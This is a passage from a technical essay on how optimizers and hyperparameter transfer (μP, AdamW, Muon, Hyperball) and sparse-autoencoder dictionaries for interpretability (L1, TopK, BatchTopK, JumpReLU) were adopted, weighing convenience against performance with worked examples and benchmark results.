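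Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, combined the two approaches to train a model with 155 billion weights for the Korean company Kakao. They used μP to transfer the learning rate between models of different widths. To adjust it for run length, they trained small models at several rates, fitted a parabola to the losses at each token count, and took its lowest point as the best rate. They then fitted a straight line to these best rates on logarithmic axes and extended it to 10 trillion tokens. The final run took about 98 times as much computing as the five small runs together. It succeeded, so the predicted rate was good enough, but testing whether it was the best would require a second run at another rate.

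Transfer can also fail. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) worked out when tuning a small model is a better use of computing than tuning the large one directly. Near the best learning rate, the loss curve is roughly a parabola, so halving the error in the rate cuts the extra loss it causes to a quarter. If the error shrinks with the small model's width n as n^(−b), the extra loss shrinks as n^(−2b). The gap in loss between a small model and a very wide one, when both are perfectly tuned, shrinks as n^(−a). For large enough budgets, transfer is the better use of computing if 2b is greater than a. Ghosh and colleagues found that even μP doesn't guarantee this. In one artificial task, the best rate shifted abruptly at a width of 8,192, so tuning smaller networks gave the wrong rate for larger ones.

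### Eleven optimizers after careful tuning

AdamW was the standard optimizer for language models throughout this period, although several papers reported that newer optimizers trained up to twice as fast. Wen et al. tested ten alternatives against AdamW on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. They tuned one setting at a time, kept every change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped.

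Much of the reported advantage over AdamW came from tuning AdamW badly. Many of the earlier papers had used GPT-3's training settings, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for a small model. Raising that rate alone made AdamW train up to twice as fast. In Wen et al.'s example search on a small model, the best rate was 0.008, more than ten times as high.

Comparing optimizers with the same settings is unfair because their best settings differ. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion. Kron, which rescales gradients with matrices, beat AdamW only with its unusually high weight decay of about 0.5, so someone who kept AdamW's settings would have concluded that Kron was worse.

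After tuning, AdamW needed at most 1.4 times as many tokens as any other optimizer to reach the same loss. The fastest were the matrix-based optimizers Muon, Kron and Soap (a relative of Shampoo). Their speedup over AdamW shrank to about 1.1 times in models with 1.2 billion weights. At that size Muon was no longer clearly faster than NAdamW, and the finished models showed no advantage over AdamW's on ten benchmarks, where the average score was 67.2 for AdamW, 67.0 for Muon and 66.7 for NAdamW. A curve fitted to the runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

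Wen et al. also recorded which settings a user has to tune again when the model or the dataset grows. They counted a setting as safe to keep if a single value gave close to the best loss in every case:

| Optimizer | Settings to tune again at a new scale |
|---|---|
| AdamW | learning rate, warm-up, weight decay, batch size |
| Soap | learning rate, warm-up, block size |
| NAdamW | learning rate, warm-up |
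| Lion | learning rate, β₂ |
| Muon | learning rate |
| Kron | learning rate |

By this count, AdamW, the standard method, was the least convenient of the six. But it was convenient in other ways, because developers already had its code, its published settings and years of practice with it.

That practice can also bias comparisons. Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget*, point out that the inventors of an optimizer know best how to tune it. As outsiders, they compared AdamW with Lion, which an automated evolutionary search had discovered, and Sophia, which estimates the curvature of the loss. For each optimizer and network design, they tried 365 combinations of settings on models with 50 million weights, then used μP to transfer the best ones to models with 2.7 billion. The results were close. Sophia had the lowest loss and Lion took the fewest GPU-hours,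 but AdamW's models did best on benchmarks, so developers had little reason to switch from AdamW to either of the others.

### Why two benchmarks disagreed

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* appeared at about the same time and ranked the optimizers differently. On its largest ordinary model, with 720 million weights, AdEMAMix and MARS performed best, ahead of Muon. The two winners both build on Adam and reduce the noise in its gradients.

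Wen et al. attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. The other team did its most thorough tuning on batches of roughly 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, whereas Wen et al. never used fewer than 400,000. Gradients from small batches are noisier, so methods that average out noise help more there, while matrix-based methods do better with large batches. Hardware probably determined the batch sizes. Wen et al. had 128 of Google's TPU chips, which need large batches to be fully used, and the other team mostly seems to have used one to eight GPUs.

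At 720 million weights, the other benchmark used batches of a million tokens, so noise is a weaker explanation there. But it reused learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 from smaller models, while Wen et al. searched for the best rates again at a similar size and found them between 0.004 and 0.008. They also tuned Muon's rate separately for different parts of the network.

Software defaults can also affect the ranking. Soap's inventors had reported a clear lead over AdamW, using a training codebase with a low weight decay and a learning rate that fell only to a tenth of its peak. In the benchmark, with the weight decay raised to 0.1 and the learning rate falling to a hundredth of its peak, AdamW beat Soap on a model with 583 million parameters.

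In longer runs of a model with 124 million weights, the same study found that AdamW did better with β₂ = 0.999 than with 0.95, the value from the well-known recipes, as expected with small batches. A small laboratory that copies 0.95 is therefore probably losing some performance.

### From Shampoo to Muon

Most of a Transformer's weights form matrices, but Adam ignores that structure because it rescales each weight separately. Any matrix acts on its input by rotating it (possibly with a reflection), stretching it by different amounts along perpendicular directions, and rotating it again. A weight matrix's gradient is also a matrix, so it can be written as G = U S Vᵀ, where U and V are the rotations and S contains the stretches, called singular values. According to PyTorch's introduction to Muon, a few large singular values usually dominate a Transformer's gradients, so rarer but useful directions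 barely affect the update.

Shampoo, which Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer published in 2018, evens out the stretches. It keeps running averages L of GGᵀ and R of GᵀG and computes:

update = L^(−1/4) × G × R^(−1/4)

If L and R contain only the current gradient, each of the two factors divides every stretch by its square root. Together they cancel S and leave U Vᵀ, which has the same directions as the gradient, but every stretch equals 1.

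Shampoo was hard to use at scale. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, note that the computation for its matrix inversions grows with the cube of a layer's width, and that the inversions can be unstable. Users split large matrices into blocks and used Adam to set the length of each step, so they had to choose a block size and run a second optimizer.

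Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues released in 2024, goes straight to U Vᵀ. At each step it does the following for every hidden weight matrix:

1. Add the new gradient to 0.95 times the running sum of old ones, and call the result M.
2. Divide M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no stretch exceeds 1, and call the result X.
3. Five times, replace X with 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X.
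4. Subtract the learning rate times X from the weights.

The third step, a Newton–Schulz iteration, needs only multiplications and additions of matrices. It leaves the directions alone and changes each stretch s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. Three stretches that start far apart end up almost equal:

| Pass | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
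| 2 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The values don't settle at exactly 1, because Jordan and colleagues chose the coefficients to raise small stretches quickly. This inaccuracy seems harmless. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten passes gave a more accurate result than five but didn't produce a better model.

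Muon keeps one running quantity per weight where Adam keeps two, so it needs less memory. In an example from PyTorch, it reduced peak memory per chip by 9 percent. But Muon works only on matrices, and in practice developers also use AdamW for the network's input and output layers, so every Muon run involves two optimizers.

### Reusing AdamW's settings

Using two optimizers normally requires two learning rates. *AdaMuon* (2025) describes this as a practical obstacle, because developers had built their training systems around one rate. Muon's step size also depends on the matrix's dimensions. In a 4,096 × 4,096 update whose singular values are all 1, each row of 4,096 entries has length 1, so a typical entry is 1/√4,096 = 1/64. In a 256 × 256 update, a typical entry is 1/16. At the same learning rate, weights in the smaller matrix move four times as far.

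Liu and colleagues, who work at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, solved both problems with one factor. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, where O is Muon's orthogonalized update and λ is the weight decay, they compute:

new weights = weights − learning rate × (0.2 × √max(A, B) × O + λ × weights)

For the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the factor is 0.2 × 64 = 12.8, which brings a typical entry from 1/64 to 0.2. For the 256 × 256 matrix, the factor is 3.2, which also gives 0.2. The target is 0.2 because AdamW's steps are usually 0.2 to 0.4 times the learning rate. Muon's steps are then about as large as AdamW's, so a developer can keep the learning rate and weight decay already tuned for AdamW.

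The other change, adding weight decay for the matrices, which Jordan's original version lacked, improved performance. When Liu and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights on 100 billion tokens, the original Muon was faster than AdamW at first, but some of the model's weights kept growing. With weight decay, Muon finished with a lower loss than both the original and AdamW. In further experiments, they estimated that Muon needed about 52 percent of AdamW's computing to reach the same loss. Wen et al. later found a far smaller gain. Liu and colleagues measured theirs only at about 20 tokens per weight, and the two groups tuned AdamW differently.

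AdamW's settings work for Muon but are not the best ones for it. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) used Moonshot's scaling factor and still searched for Muon's learning rate. The best peak rates for two small models were 0.005 and 0.004, both higher than AdamW's. A developer who skips that search saves trial runs but loses some performance.

The factor also creates a problem when models grow. Qiu and colleagues calculated that plain Muon, whose updates have a largest stretch of 1 at any width, can keep the same learning rate when a network's layers widen in proportion. Moonshot's factor multiplies that stretch by 12.8 at width 4,096 and by 25.6 at width 16,384, so the same rate has twice the effect in the wider network. Qiu and colleagues call matching AdamW's step size an incorrect rule for scaling. The factor makes it easier to switch from AdamW to Muon but harder to scale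 up from a small Muon run to a large one.

PyTorch's *Muon* offers both versions. Moonshot's factor is an option called "match_rms_adamw", but the default is Jordan's original scaling, with a learning rate of 0.001. A user who switches from AdamW at that rate and overlooks the option gets steps 12.8 times smaller in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix than with Moonshot's factor. The example code in the documentation uses a rate of 0.02, which gives a typical step of 0.0003 in that matrix, within the normal range for AdamW at 0.001. The defaults could make Muon look poor in a first trial, as AMSGrad's did on CIFAR-10.

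### Adoption from 2025 to 2026

Moonshot first used the new version for Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights, and then in 2025 for Kimi K2, which has a trillion. Kimi K2 used a variant called MuonClip and, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in its loss. PyTorch reports that Zhipu AI also trained GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 with Muon, and DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion weights. GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kakao's model all came out in 2026.

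*MeqMuon* (2026) gives the factor as 0.2 for Moonlight and Kimi K2 and 0.18 for DeepSeek-V4. The small difference suggests that DeepSeek chose its own value rather than copying Moonshot's, but it still kept the idea of matching AdamW. Newer variants do the same, and compatibility with AdamW has become a normal feature of optimizers meant to replace it. For example, the code in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) uses 0.2 by default so that AdamW's learning rate still works.

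Widely used training software added support for Muon only after the first large models had been trained with it. DeepSpeed, a library for training on many chips, joined all gradients into one long list, which suits Adam because Adam treats every weight separately. Muon needs whole matrices, so DeepSpeed's developers had to move its update before this step. NVIDIA's library Megatron Core divided the optimizer's work evenly among chips, even when that split a layer between them, so NVIDIA built a version for Muon that gives each chip complete layers.

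After this work, Muon took only slightly more time than AdamW. In NVIDIA's tests on Kimi K2, each chip did 1,029 trillion operations a second on the model itself with Muon, 2 percent fewer than the 1,051 trillion with AdamW. The difference was 4 percent on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights.

### Transfer rules and Hyperball

Researchers still disagree about whether Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow. Qiu and colleagues derived a μP rule for each matrix-based optimizer and made weight decay inversely proportional to the width. With these rules, Muon, Soap and Shampoo were all about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW, from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. When they kept the learning rate and weight decay constant, the advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew. When they divided both by the width, which works well for AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW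 at 1.4 billion weights.

Weight decay may explain the decline that Wen et al. saw. They had classified Muon's weight decay as safe to keep at a new scale, but Qiu and colleagues found that keeping it constant can be a poor choice. Small mistakes matter because the loss falls so slowly with extra compute that a 2 percent difference in loss can correspond to a 40 percent difference in estimated compute. The two groups also used different data and batch sizes, so this explanation isn't certain.

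It is also unclear how closely users must follow the rules. Kim and colleagues trained with Muon but divided the learning rate by the width, which Qiu and colleagues consider the wrong rule for Muon. The best rate still stayed the same as they made their network eight times as wide.

A different approach is to remove the setting that causes the trouble. In a network with normalization layers, weight decay mostly controls how fast the direction of the weights turns. Hyperball, from Wen and colleagues' sequel to the eleven-optimizer comparison, controls the turning directly. It keeps each weight matrix at its starting length R and does three things at every step:

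1. Take the update from Adam, Muon or another optimizer, and rescale it to length 1.
2. Subtract the learning rate × R × this update from the weights.
3. Rescale the weights to length R.

If R is 10 and the learning rate is 0.01, the step has length 0.1 and turns the weights by at most about 0.01 radians. If R is 1,000, the step has length 10, but the maximum turn is the same. The learning rate therefore sets the approximate maximum angle of each turn, in small and large matrices alike. These matrices no longer need weight decay.

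Wen and colleagues measured how much the best learning rate changed as they varied the depth from 4 to 512 layers and, separately, the width from 128 to 2,048. It changed by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball and 2 to 4 with ordinary AdamW and Muon. The learning rates they tested were spaced by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, so the change with Hyperball was one step, the smallest they could have detected.

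Hyperball also improved performance. On models with 1.2 billion weights, Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30 percent faster than AdamW, compared with about 10 percent for Muon with weight decay. It started slightly behind and overtook only as the learning rate fell, so a developer who judged it halfway through a run could have rejected it. On a public benchmark that counts training steps, Hyperball cut Adam's steps from 5,625 to 4,875, although the 5,625 figure comes from a single run. A tuned version of Muon took 3,325 steps with or without Hyperball. This difference would be expected if Hyperball helps partly by making up for imperfect tuning.

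In *Optimistic Dual Averaging Unifies Modern Optimizers*, Pethick, Machacek and colleagues (2026) remove the need to tune weight decay in another way. Their wrapper, SODA, shrinks the weights towards their starting values by a fraction of about 1/k at step k, so nobody has to choose the fraction. In their tests, it did better than tuned weight decay. They limit the claim to training that uses each piece of data once, because training on repeated data may need an adjustable decay strength.

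### Better performance or greater convenience

Muon is the first optimizer in a decade to replace AdamW in several very large models, so it is a good test of whether convenience or performance decides which optimizers become standard.

Developers accepted a lot of inconvenience to get better performance, which is evidence that performance drove their choice. Moonshot had to write its own code to gather complete matrices across chips, and it trained Kimi K2 before NVIDIA described its support for Muon. If ready-made software and familiar settings had driven the choice, everyone would have stayed with AdamW. Convenience also doesn't easily explain why the developers named above chose Muon over NAdamW, which is simpler and almost identical to AdamW. In Wen et al.'s runs with 1.2 billion weights, NAdamW was about as fast as Muon. The developers probably expected a larger gain from Muon at their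 own scale, in line with Moonshot's estimate.

Shampoo, Soap and Kron offer evidence that convenience helps decide which optimizers become standard. Shampoo, which evens out gradients, dates from 2018, and a version of it won the AlgoPerf competition, but it did not become standard for language models. Muon uses nearly the same update and is much simpler to run. On small models, Soap and Kron overtook Muon once the training data reached about 160 tokens per weight. Moonlight was trained with Muon on 5.7 trillion tokens, or roughly 350 per weight, so on that evidence Soap or Kron might have suited it better. But Soap has three settings to tune again at each new scale and takes more time per step, and Kron does not beat AdamW at AdamW's usual weight decay. Qiu and colleagues measured similar gains for Muon, Soap and Shampoo, and call Muon "the easiest to use, tune, and scale".

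Jordan and colleagues showed in 2024 that Muon was fast on small models, but large-scale use began only after Moonshot made it more convenient and added weight decay, which lowered the loss in long runs. Convenience and performance improved at once, as they had with AdamW and batch normalization, so the timing fits the idea that convenience drove adoption but doesn't prove it. Kimi K2's success then gave later developers a reason to imitate it.

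The explanation that fits best is that developers would rebuild their training systems for a matrix-based optimizer only if they expected a substantial gain, and that among the optimizers that met this condition, they chose the one whose settings they could predict. Predictability matters more for large language models than it did for Adam's early users, because somebody training a small network could repeat a failed run.

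### Automated tuning

If AI agents take over tuning experiments, they could weaken the pressure towards convenient methods. An agent can start runs, read the results and choose the next settings without taking up a researcher's time. That would help most with methods that have many settings. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* reports that the developers of Falcon-H1, a family of models that mixes Transformer blocks with another type of block, jointly tuned 35 multipliers for its parts. Few teams would attempt such tedious work by hand, but an agent could do it.

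Agents save labour, but the runs still need computing. Kakao's search used small runs totalling about 65 zettaFLOPs (a zettaFLOP is 10²¹ calculations), or 1 percent of the final run. Searching over model size as well would have added 240 zettaFLOPs and brought the total to about 5 percent. If agents made the larger search effortless to supervise, a developer could probably spare the computation. A second attempt at the final run would take as much computation as 98 of the original searches, however little human work it involved. Automation should therefore make it less important for a method to have few settings, but developers would still depend just as much on settings that carry over from small models to large ones.

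Optimizer research in 2026 still aims to reduce tuning. SODA's main selling point is that it has one setting fewer, and Hyperball's designers emphasize that its learning rate carries over to larger models. When Wen and colleagues compared Hyperball with AdamW on a model with 8 billion weights, they chose the settings of both runs by hand. Kim and colleagues searched only for the learning rate and fixed the batch size at a value that made full use of their chips. If agents had already made tuning easy, these researchers would have had less reason to limit it. A clearer sign of that change would be a developer choosing Soap over Muon for a very long run because an agent had found the right settings for Soap.

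## 2023 to 2026: TopK dictionaries in interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained model represents internally. One of their main tools, the sparse autoencoder, originally used a penalty that was hard to set, and in 2024 researchers started switching to a version without one. It is much harder to tell whether an interpretation is correct than to measure an optimizer's speed and loss, so convenience could have more influence here than in the choice of optimizer.

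### Rewriting activations

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list from layer to layer. In GPT-2 Small the list has 768 numbers. These numbers are rarely interpretable individually, because a single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which each concept has a direction in the space of activations and the directions overlap slightly, so the model can represent more concepts than the space has dimensions. The overlaps cause little interference as long as few concepts are present at once.

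A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions, which researchers call features. Its encoder turns the activations x into a longer list z that is mostly zeros, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc × (x − b) + c)

reconstruction = W_dec × z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the network learns both matrices and the constants b and c. Each column of W_dec is one dictionary entry, and z gives the amount of each entry in the mixture. If training succeeds, an entry stands for a single concept, which researchers can identify by reading the texts that activate it.

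L0, the number of active entries, is hard to minimize directly. A small change to an active value leaves the count the same, so the gradient is zero. The dictionaries that Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained in 2023 use an L1 penalty instead, which adds up the values:

loss = ‖x − reconstruction‖² + λ × (sum of the values in z)

The L1 penalty has theoretical support. Finding the best combination of a few dictionary entries exactly is computationally intractable in general, but the L1 version of the problem is convex when the dictionary is fixed. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary during training, so its full training problem is not convex.

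### Shrinkage and the choice of λ

Suppose an input contains four entries with strengths 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.1, and the entries do not overlap. Each value z then contributes (strength − z)² + λz to the loss. The lowest point is at z = strength − λ/2, or at zero if that would be negative. With λ = 1, the penalty subtracts 0.5 from every strength and removes those below 0.5. TopK, which keeps the k largest values, leaves the survivors alone:

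| Method | Values | Active entries | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, λ = 1 | 2.5, 0.7, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.17 |

Both methods use two entries, but the L1 penalty makes the error about four times as large because it shrinks the values it keeps.

The example also shows why λ is hard to choose. If another model's activations are twice as large, the strengths become 6.0, 2.4, 0.8 and 0.2, and the same λ leaves three entries active instead of two. Rescaling the activations first removes this difference, but the right λ still depends on how the strengths are spread. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained dictionaries on a small artificial network. Raising λ from 0.003 to 0.1, a factor of 33, reduced L0 only from 14.7 to 4.4.

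Bal also measured the shrinkage by keeping each dictionary's choice of active entries and recalculating the best values for them. With the L1 penalty, the best values were on average 22.5 percent higher than the encoder's, and using them removed 91 percent of the squared error. With TopK, the average change was −0.05 percent, but the recalculation still removed 65 percent of the squared error. TopK's values were therefore also inaccurate, but not systematically too low.

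### TopK from 2013 to 2024

TopK predates its use in interpretability by ten years. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), Makhzani and Frey used only TopK to test whether sparsity alone helps a network learn useful features from images. Earlier methods had combined penalties, sampling steps and special activation functions, and some did not guarantee a sparse result for every input. Makhzani and Frey described their autoencoders as "simple to train", and classifiers built on the learned features outperformed several more complicated methods on handwritten digits and photographs of toys.

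They also proved that the k largest values belong to the right entries if:

k × μ ≤ smallest true value / (2 × largest true value)

Here μ is the largest overlap between any two entries, from 0 for perpendicular entries to 1 for identical ones. The right-hand side is at most 0.5, so with k = 25 no two entries may overlap by more than 0.02. But by the Welch bound, any 4,096 entries in 768 dimensions include a pair that overlaps by at least 0.03. The theorem therefore does not cover the kind of dictionaries researchers now train on language models, much as Adam's convergence proof did not cover neural networks.

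In 2023, interpretability researchers mostly used the L1 penalty, despite TopK's simplicity. That changed with *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, in which OpenAI researchers trained a TopK dictionary with 16 million entries on GPT-4. They cited both convenience and performance as reasons for switching.

They claimed that TopK is convenient because users can set L0 directly, which makes it quicker to compare dictionaries and try out changes. Direct control follows from the design and needs no experiment. Their charts illustrate the benefit for comparisons. To show results at an L0 of exactly 128, they could train TopK dictionaries with k = 128, but for the other methods they had to interpolate between dictionaries with different values of L0.

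Experiments supported the performance claims. With 32,768 entries, TopK reconstructed activations better than the L1 version at the same L0, and about as well as Gated autoencoders, which choose the active entries and estimate their values separately. TopK's lead over L1 grew with dictionary size. Replacing the language model's activations with TopK's reconstructions also harmed its predictions less. Simple automatic explanations identified over 1.5 times as many of the activations of TopK entries as of L1 entries, with slightly more false positives. Correcting L1's shrinkage closed only part of the reconstruction gap, so TopK's advantage must also have another cause.

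Bal repeated the comparison independently. Because the artificial network had known features, Bal could also count how many of its 22 well-represented features had a dictionary entry pointing in nearly the same direction:

| Method | L0 | Reconstruction loss | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| L1, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
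| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| L1, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |

TopK had lower reconstruction loss throughout, but it recovered clearly more features only when L0 was low. Like AdamW, TopK was both easier to tune and better performing, so we can't tell from its spread which advantage led people to adopt it.

### BatchTopK and JumpReLU

TopK gives every input the same number of entries, although a technical sentence probably contains more concepts than a full stop. The OpenAI researchers themselves called this restriction "likely suboptimal". Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relaxed it in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* by fixing only the average number of entries per input. For a batch of n inputs, BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest values in the whole batch.

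Suppose a batch contains two inputs, the earlier one with strengths 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.1, and another with strengths 5.0, 4.0, 2.0 and 0.3. With k = 2, TopK keeps the two largest values from each input, so it drops the 2.0 and has a total squared error of 4.26. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values in the batch, one from the first input and three from the second, which reduces the error to 1.70.

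After training, BatchTopK switches to a fixed threshold so that an input's result doesn't depend on the other inputs in its batch. The software estimates this threshold by averaging the smallest value kept in each batch over many batches, so the user doesn't have to tune it. On GPT-2 Small, Bussmann and colleagues found that some tokens activated a single entry and others more than 80.

JumpReLU also lets the number of active entries vary. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) gave each entry its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged, which avoids shrinkage. With a threshold of 0.5 for all four entries, the first input would give 3.0, 1.2, 0 and 0, the same as TopK. The loss penalizes L0 directly, and because L0 provides no gradient for training, the method uses an approximate one.

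The cost is that the user again has to search for a penalty weight. Bussmann and colleagues needed these weights to give JumpReLU dictionaries about the same L0 as the others:

| L0 wanted | Penalty weight, GPT-2 Small | Penalty weight, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| 32 | 0.0018 | 0.005 |
| 64 | 0.0008 | 0.001 |

With JumpReLU, halving L0 on GPT-2 Small required slightly more than doubling the weight of the sparsity penalty. On Gemma 2 2B, it required multiplying the weight by four or five, so the rule for one model did not work for the other. JumpReLU also needs a bandwidth, which controls the approximate gradient, but 0.001 worked for both models.

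Neither JumpReLU nor TopK dictionaries clearly performed better in 2024. Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that JumpReLU reconstructed activations better than TopK and Gated dictionaries at equal sparsity on Gemma 2 9B. Bussmann and colleagues objected that this comparison used whichever JumpReLU dictionaries came closest to the desired L0, and that some were far from it. In their own tests, BatchTopK beat TopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at every sparsity level tested, but JumpReLU degraded the model's predictions less with 32 or 64 active entries.

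### Dead entries and the wrong k

An entry that never makes the top k has no effect on the loss, so it gets no gradient and may never become active again. Makhzani and Frey had already met this problem with k = 15, and solved it by starting at k = 100 and lowering k gradually over the first half of training. In the OpenAI experiments, up to 90 percent of entries stopped activating, or "died", when nothing was done to prevent it. OpenAI cut the share to 7 percent in its largest dictionary by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a second loss that trains dead entries to reconstruct what the active ones miss.

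The second loss adds back two settings, its weight and the number of dead entries it uses. According to Bussmann and colleagues, users normally leave these at 1/32 and 512. TopK therefore has about as many settings as the L1 version, but the extra ones have defaults that people reuse across models.

A more serious objection is that k can be easy to set and still be wrong. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes an artificial model in which 11 features are active on average. A dictionary with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. At an L0 of 5, every entry mixed several features that tend to occur together. At 18, some entries were also mixtures, but many were still correct. A user with a real model doesn't know the right number, so they have to choose k by some other measure.

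Reconstruction loss is a poor basis for choosing k. In Bal's results, raising k from 4 to 13 cut the loss by 97 percent while the share of recovered features fell from 100 to 11 percent, so a user who picked the k with the lowest loss would have chosen the worst dictionary. This is no reason to go back to the L1 version, which has the same problem, but it limits how much work TopK saves.

Changing k after training does not solve the problem either. The OpenAI researchers found that reconstruction became much worse when they kept many more entries than in training. Training with two values of k at once fixed this but made results slightly worse at the original k.

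### SynthSAEBench

If L1 and JumpReLU dictionaries could also hit a chosen L0 automatically, TopK would lose its advantage in control, and any remaining difference would have to come from something else. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this case in *SynthSAEBench* (February 2026). They generated artificial 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 known features. Some features are common and most are rare, some tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies, so that a feature like "poodle" appears only when "dog" does.

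Their controller measures L0 after every training step and changes the penalty weight slightly:

new weight = old weight × (1 ± 0.0003 × tanh(10 × relative error in L0))

The controller uses the plus sign if L0 is too high and the minus sign if it is too low. If the target is 25 and L0 stays at 30, the relative error is 0.2 and the weight grows by 0.029 percent per step, doubling in about 2,400 steps. A full training run has roughly 195,000 steps. When L0 is already moving towards the target, the controller makes the changes a hundred times smaller to avoid overshooting.

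The website for Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* lists F1 and alignment scores for dictionaries that all had 4,096 entries. F1 measures how well an entry detects the feature it matches best. It accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Alignment is the average similarity between entries and the directions of their matched features, and its maximum is also 1.

| Method | F1 at L0 = 20 | F1 at L0 = 25 | Alignment at L0 = 25 | Variance explained at L0 = 25 |
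|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.860 | 0.879 | 0.793 | 77.9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.753 | 79.5% |
| BatchTopK | 0.818 | 0.732 | 0.757 | 79.2% |
| L1 | 0.578 | 0.556 | 0.604 | 76.5% |
| Matching pursuit | 0.444 | 0.446 | 0.693 | 83.5% |

Even with the controller setting their L0, the L1 dictionaries had F1 scores 0.18 to 0.24 lower than BatchTopK. Researchers who dropped the L1 penalty therefore gained better dictionaries as well as convenience. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, so the result is more direct evidence for its later variants than for the 2024 version.

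BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed almost equally at the same L0. Lowering L0 from 25 to 20 improved their F1 scores by about 0.09, whereas switching between the methods changed the scores by less than 0.01. The true L0 of the 4,096 most common features is about 25, so both methods did best at an L0 below the true value.

But JumpReLU was harder to get working. With settings recommended by Anthropic, about 200 of its entries died. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the starting thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, made the entries longer at the start and added the second loss from TopK. Together, these changes fixed most of the problem. BatchTopK needed no controller, but some of its entries died at an L0 of 15. The L1 dictionaries had no trouble with dead entries as long as the penalty increased gradually early in training.

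The best method was Matryoshka BatchTopK, which led by 0.15 in F1 at an L0 of 25. It led JumpReLU by 0.055 when each method was scored at the better of its two L0 values. During training, the first 128, 512 and 2,048 entries and the full 4,096 must each reconstruct the input on their own, which encourages the network to put general concepts first. The user can still set k directly but also has to choose the group sizes. Even this method fell well short of classifiers trained on labelled examples.

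Matching pursuit, which picks entries one at a time and subtracts each before picking the next, had the best reconstruction but the worst F1. This weakens part of the original case for TopK, which relied heavily on reconstruction. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues found a similar pattern on real language models. Better scores on the usual measures did not reliably lead to better practical performance, and Matryoshka dictionaries scored slightly worse on those measures but separated concepts much better.

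### Bringing a penalty back

TopK's designers removed the L1 penalty to avoid shrinkage, but a penalty can be limited to the values TopK discards. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, June 2026) tested this on image models. In the example with strengths 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.1, the paper's first penalty would apply to 0.4 and 0.1 but not to the two selected values. This penalty trains entries to stay near zero unless they are among the strongest.

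Each dictionary's score measures how similar the images that activate the same entry are to one another. In all 18 combinations of model, dataset and k, the penalty raised the average score, while the share of variance explained changed by at most half a percentage point. The gain varied a lot. With k = 32 on ImageNet, the score rose from 0.346 to 0.474 for one model and from 0.586 to 0.594 for another.

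The second penalty divides the sum of the values by the square root of the sum of their squares. Doubling every value leaves this ratio unchanged, so the network cannot reduce the penalty by shrinking all the values equally. The penalty made reconstruction less sensitive to changing k after training.

Both penalties need a weight, which Jacquier and colleagues chose separately for each combination using validation data. A wide range of weights helped, so a rough search would probably be enough. The penalties improve interpretability but bring back a setting that TopK had eliminated, so whether other researchers adopt them would be a useful test of how much convenience matters.

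### Entries that never become active

Bal's July 2026 audit raises doubts about how researchers judge any of these dictionaries. Researchers often count a feature as recovered if an entry's decoder direction nearly matches the feature's direction, but the encoder determines whether the entry becomes active. Bal presented each feature on its own 500 times and checked whether the matching entry became active.

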